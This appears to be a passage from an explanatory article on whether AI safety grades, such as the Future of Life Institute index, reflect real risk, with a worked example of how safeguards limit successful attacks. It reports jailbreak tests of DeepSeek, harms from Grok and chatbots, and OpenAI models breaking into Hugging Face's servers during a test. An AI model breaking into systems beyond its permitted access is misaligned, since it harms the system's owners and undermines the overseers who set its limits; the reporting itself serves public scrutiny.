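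It is harder to establish whether smaller developers do less safety work. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish a company that hides good work from one that does none, and that it has to take companies' official reports as true. DeepSeek kept some of its test results private, so its F for risk assessment partly reflects a lack of disclosure. Grok's sexualised images are direct evidence of poor safeguards at xAI, and CAISI's jailbreak tests are direct evidence of poor safeguards at DeepSeek, but Cohere, G42 and Naver have had no comparable public testing.

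Neither the safety index nor the White House study contains the information needed to assess the claim about risk. How much harm a model causes depends on what it can do, how many people try to misuse it and how often its safeguards stop them. For example, if criminals attempt 1,000 attacks with a closed model, its safeguards block 95% of them and a fifth of the remaining 50 succeed, there will be ten successful attacks. A weaker open model with no working safeguards would produce 50 if 5% of 1,000 attempts succeeded but only five if 0.5% did, and its developer would get the same poor grade in both cases.

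Models from companies with high grades can still cause harm. The largest developers have the most capable systems and many more users. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots. In July 2026, the same month OpenAI placed second in the index, its models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test.
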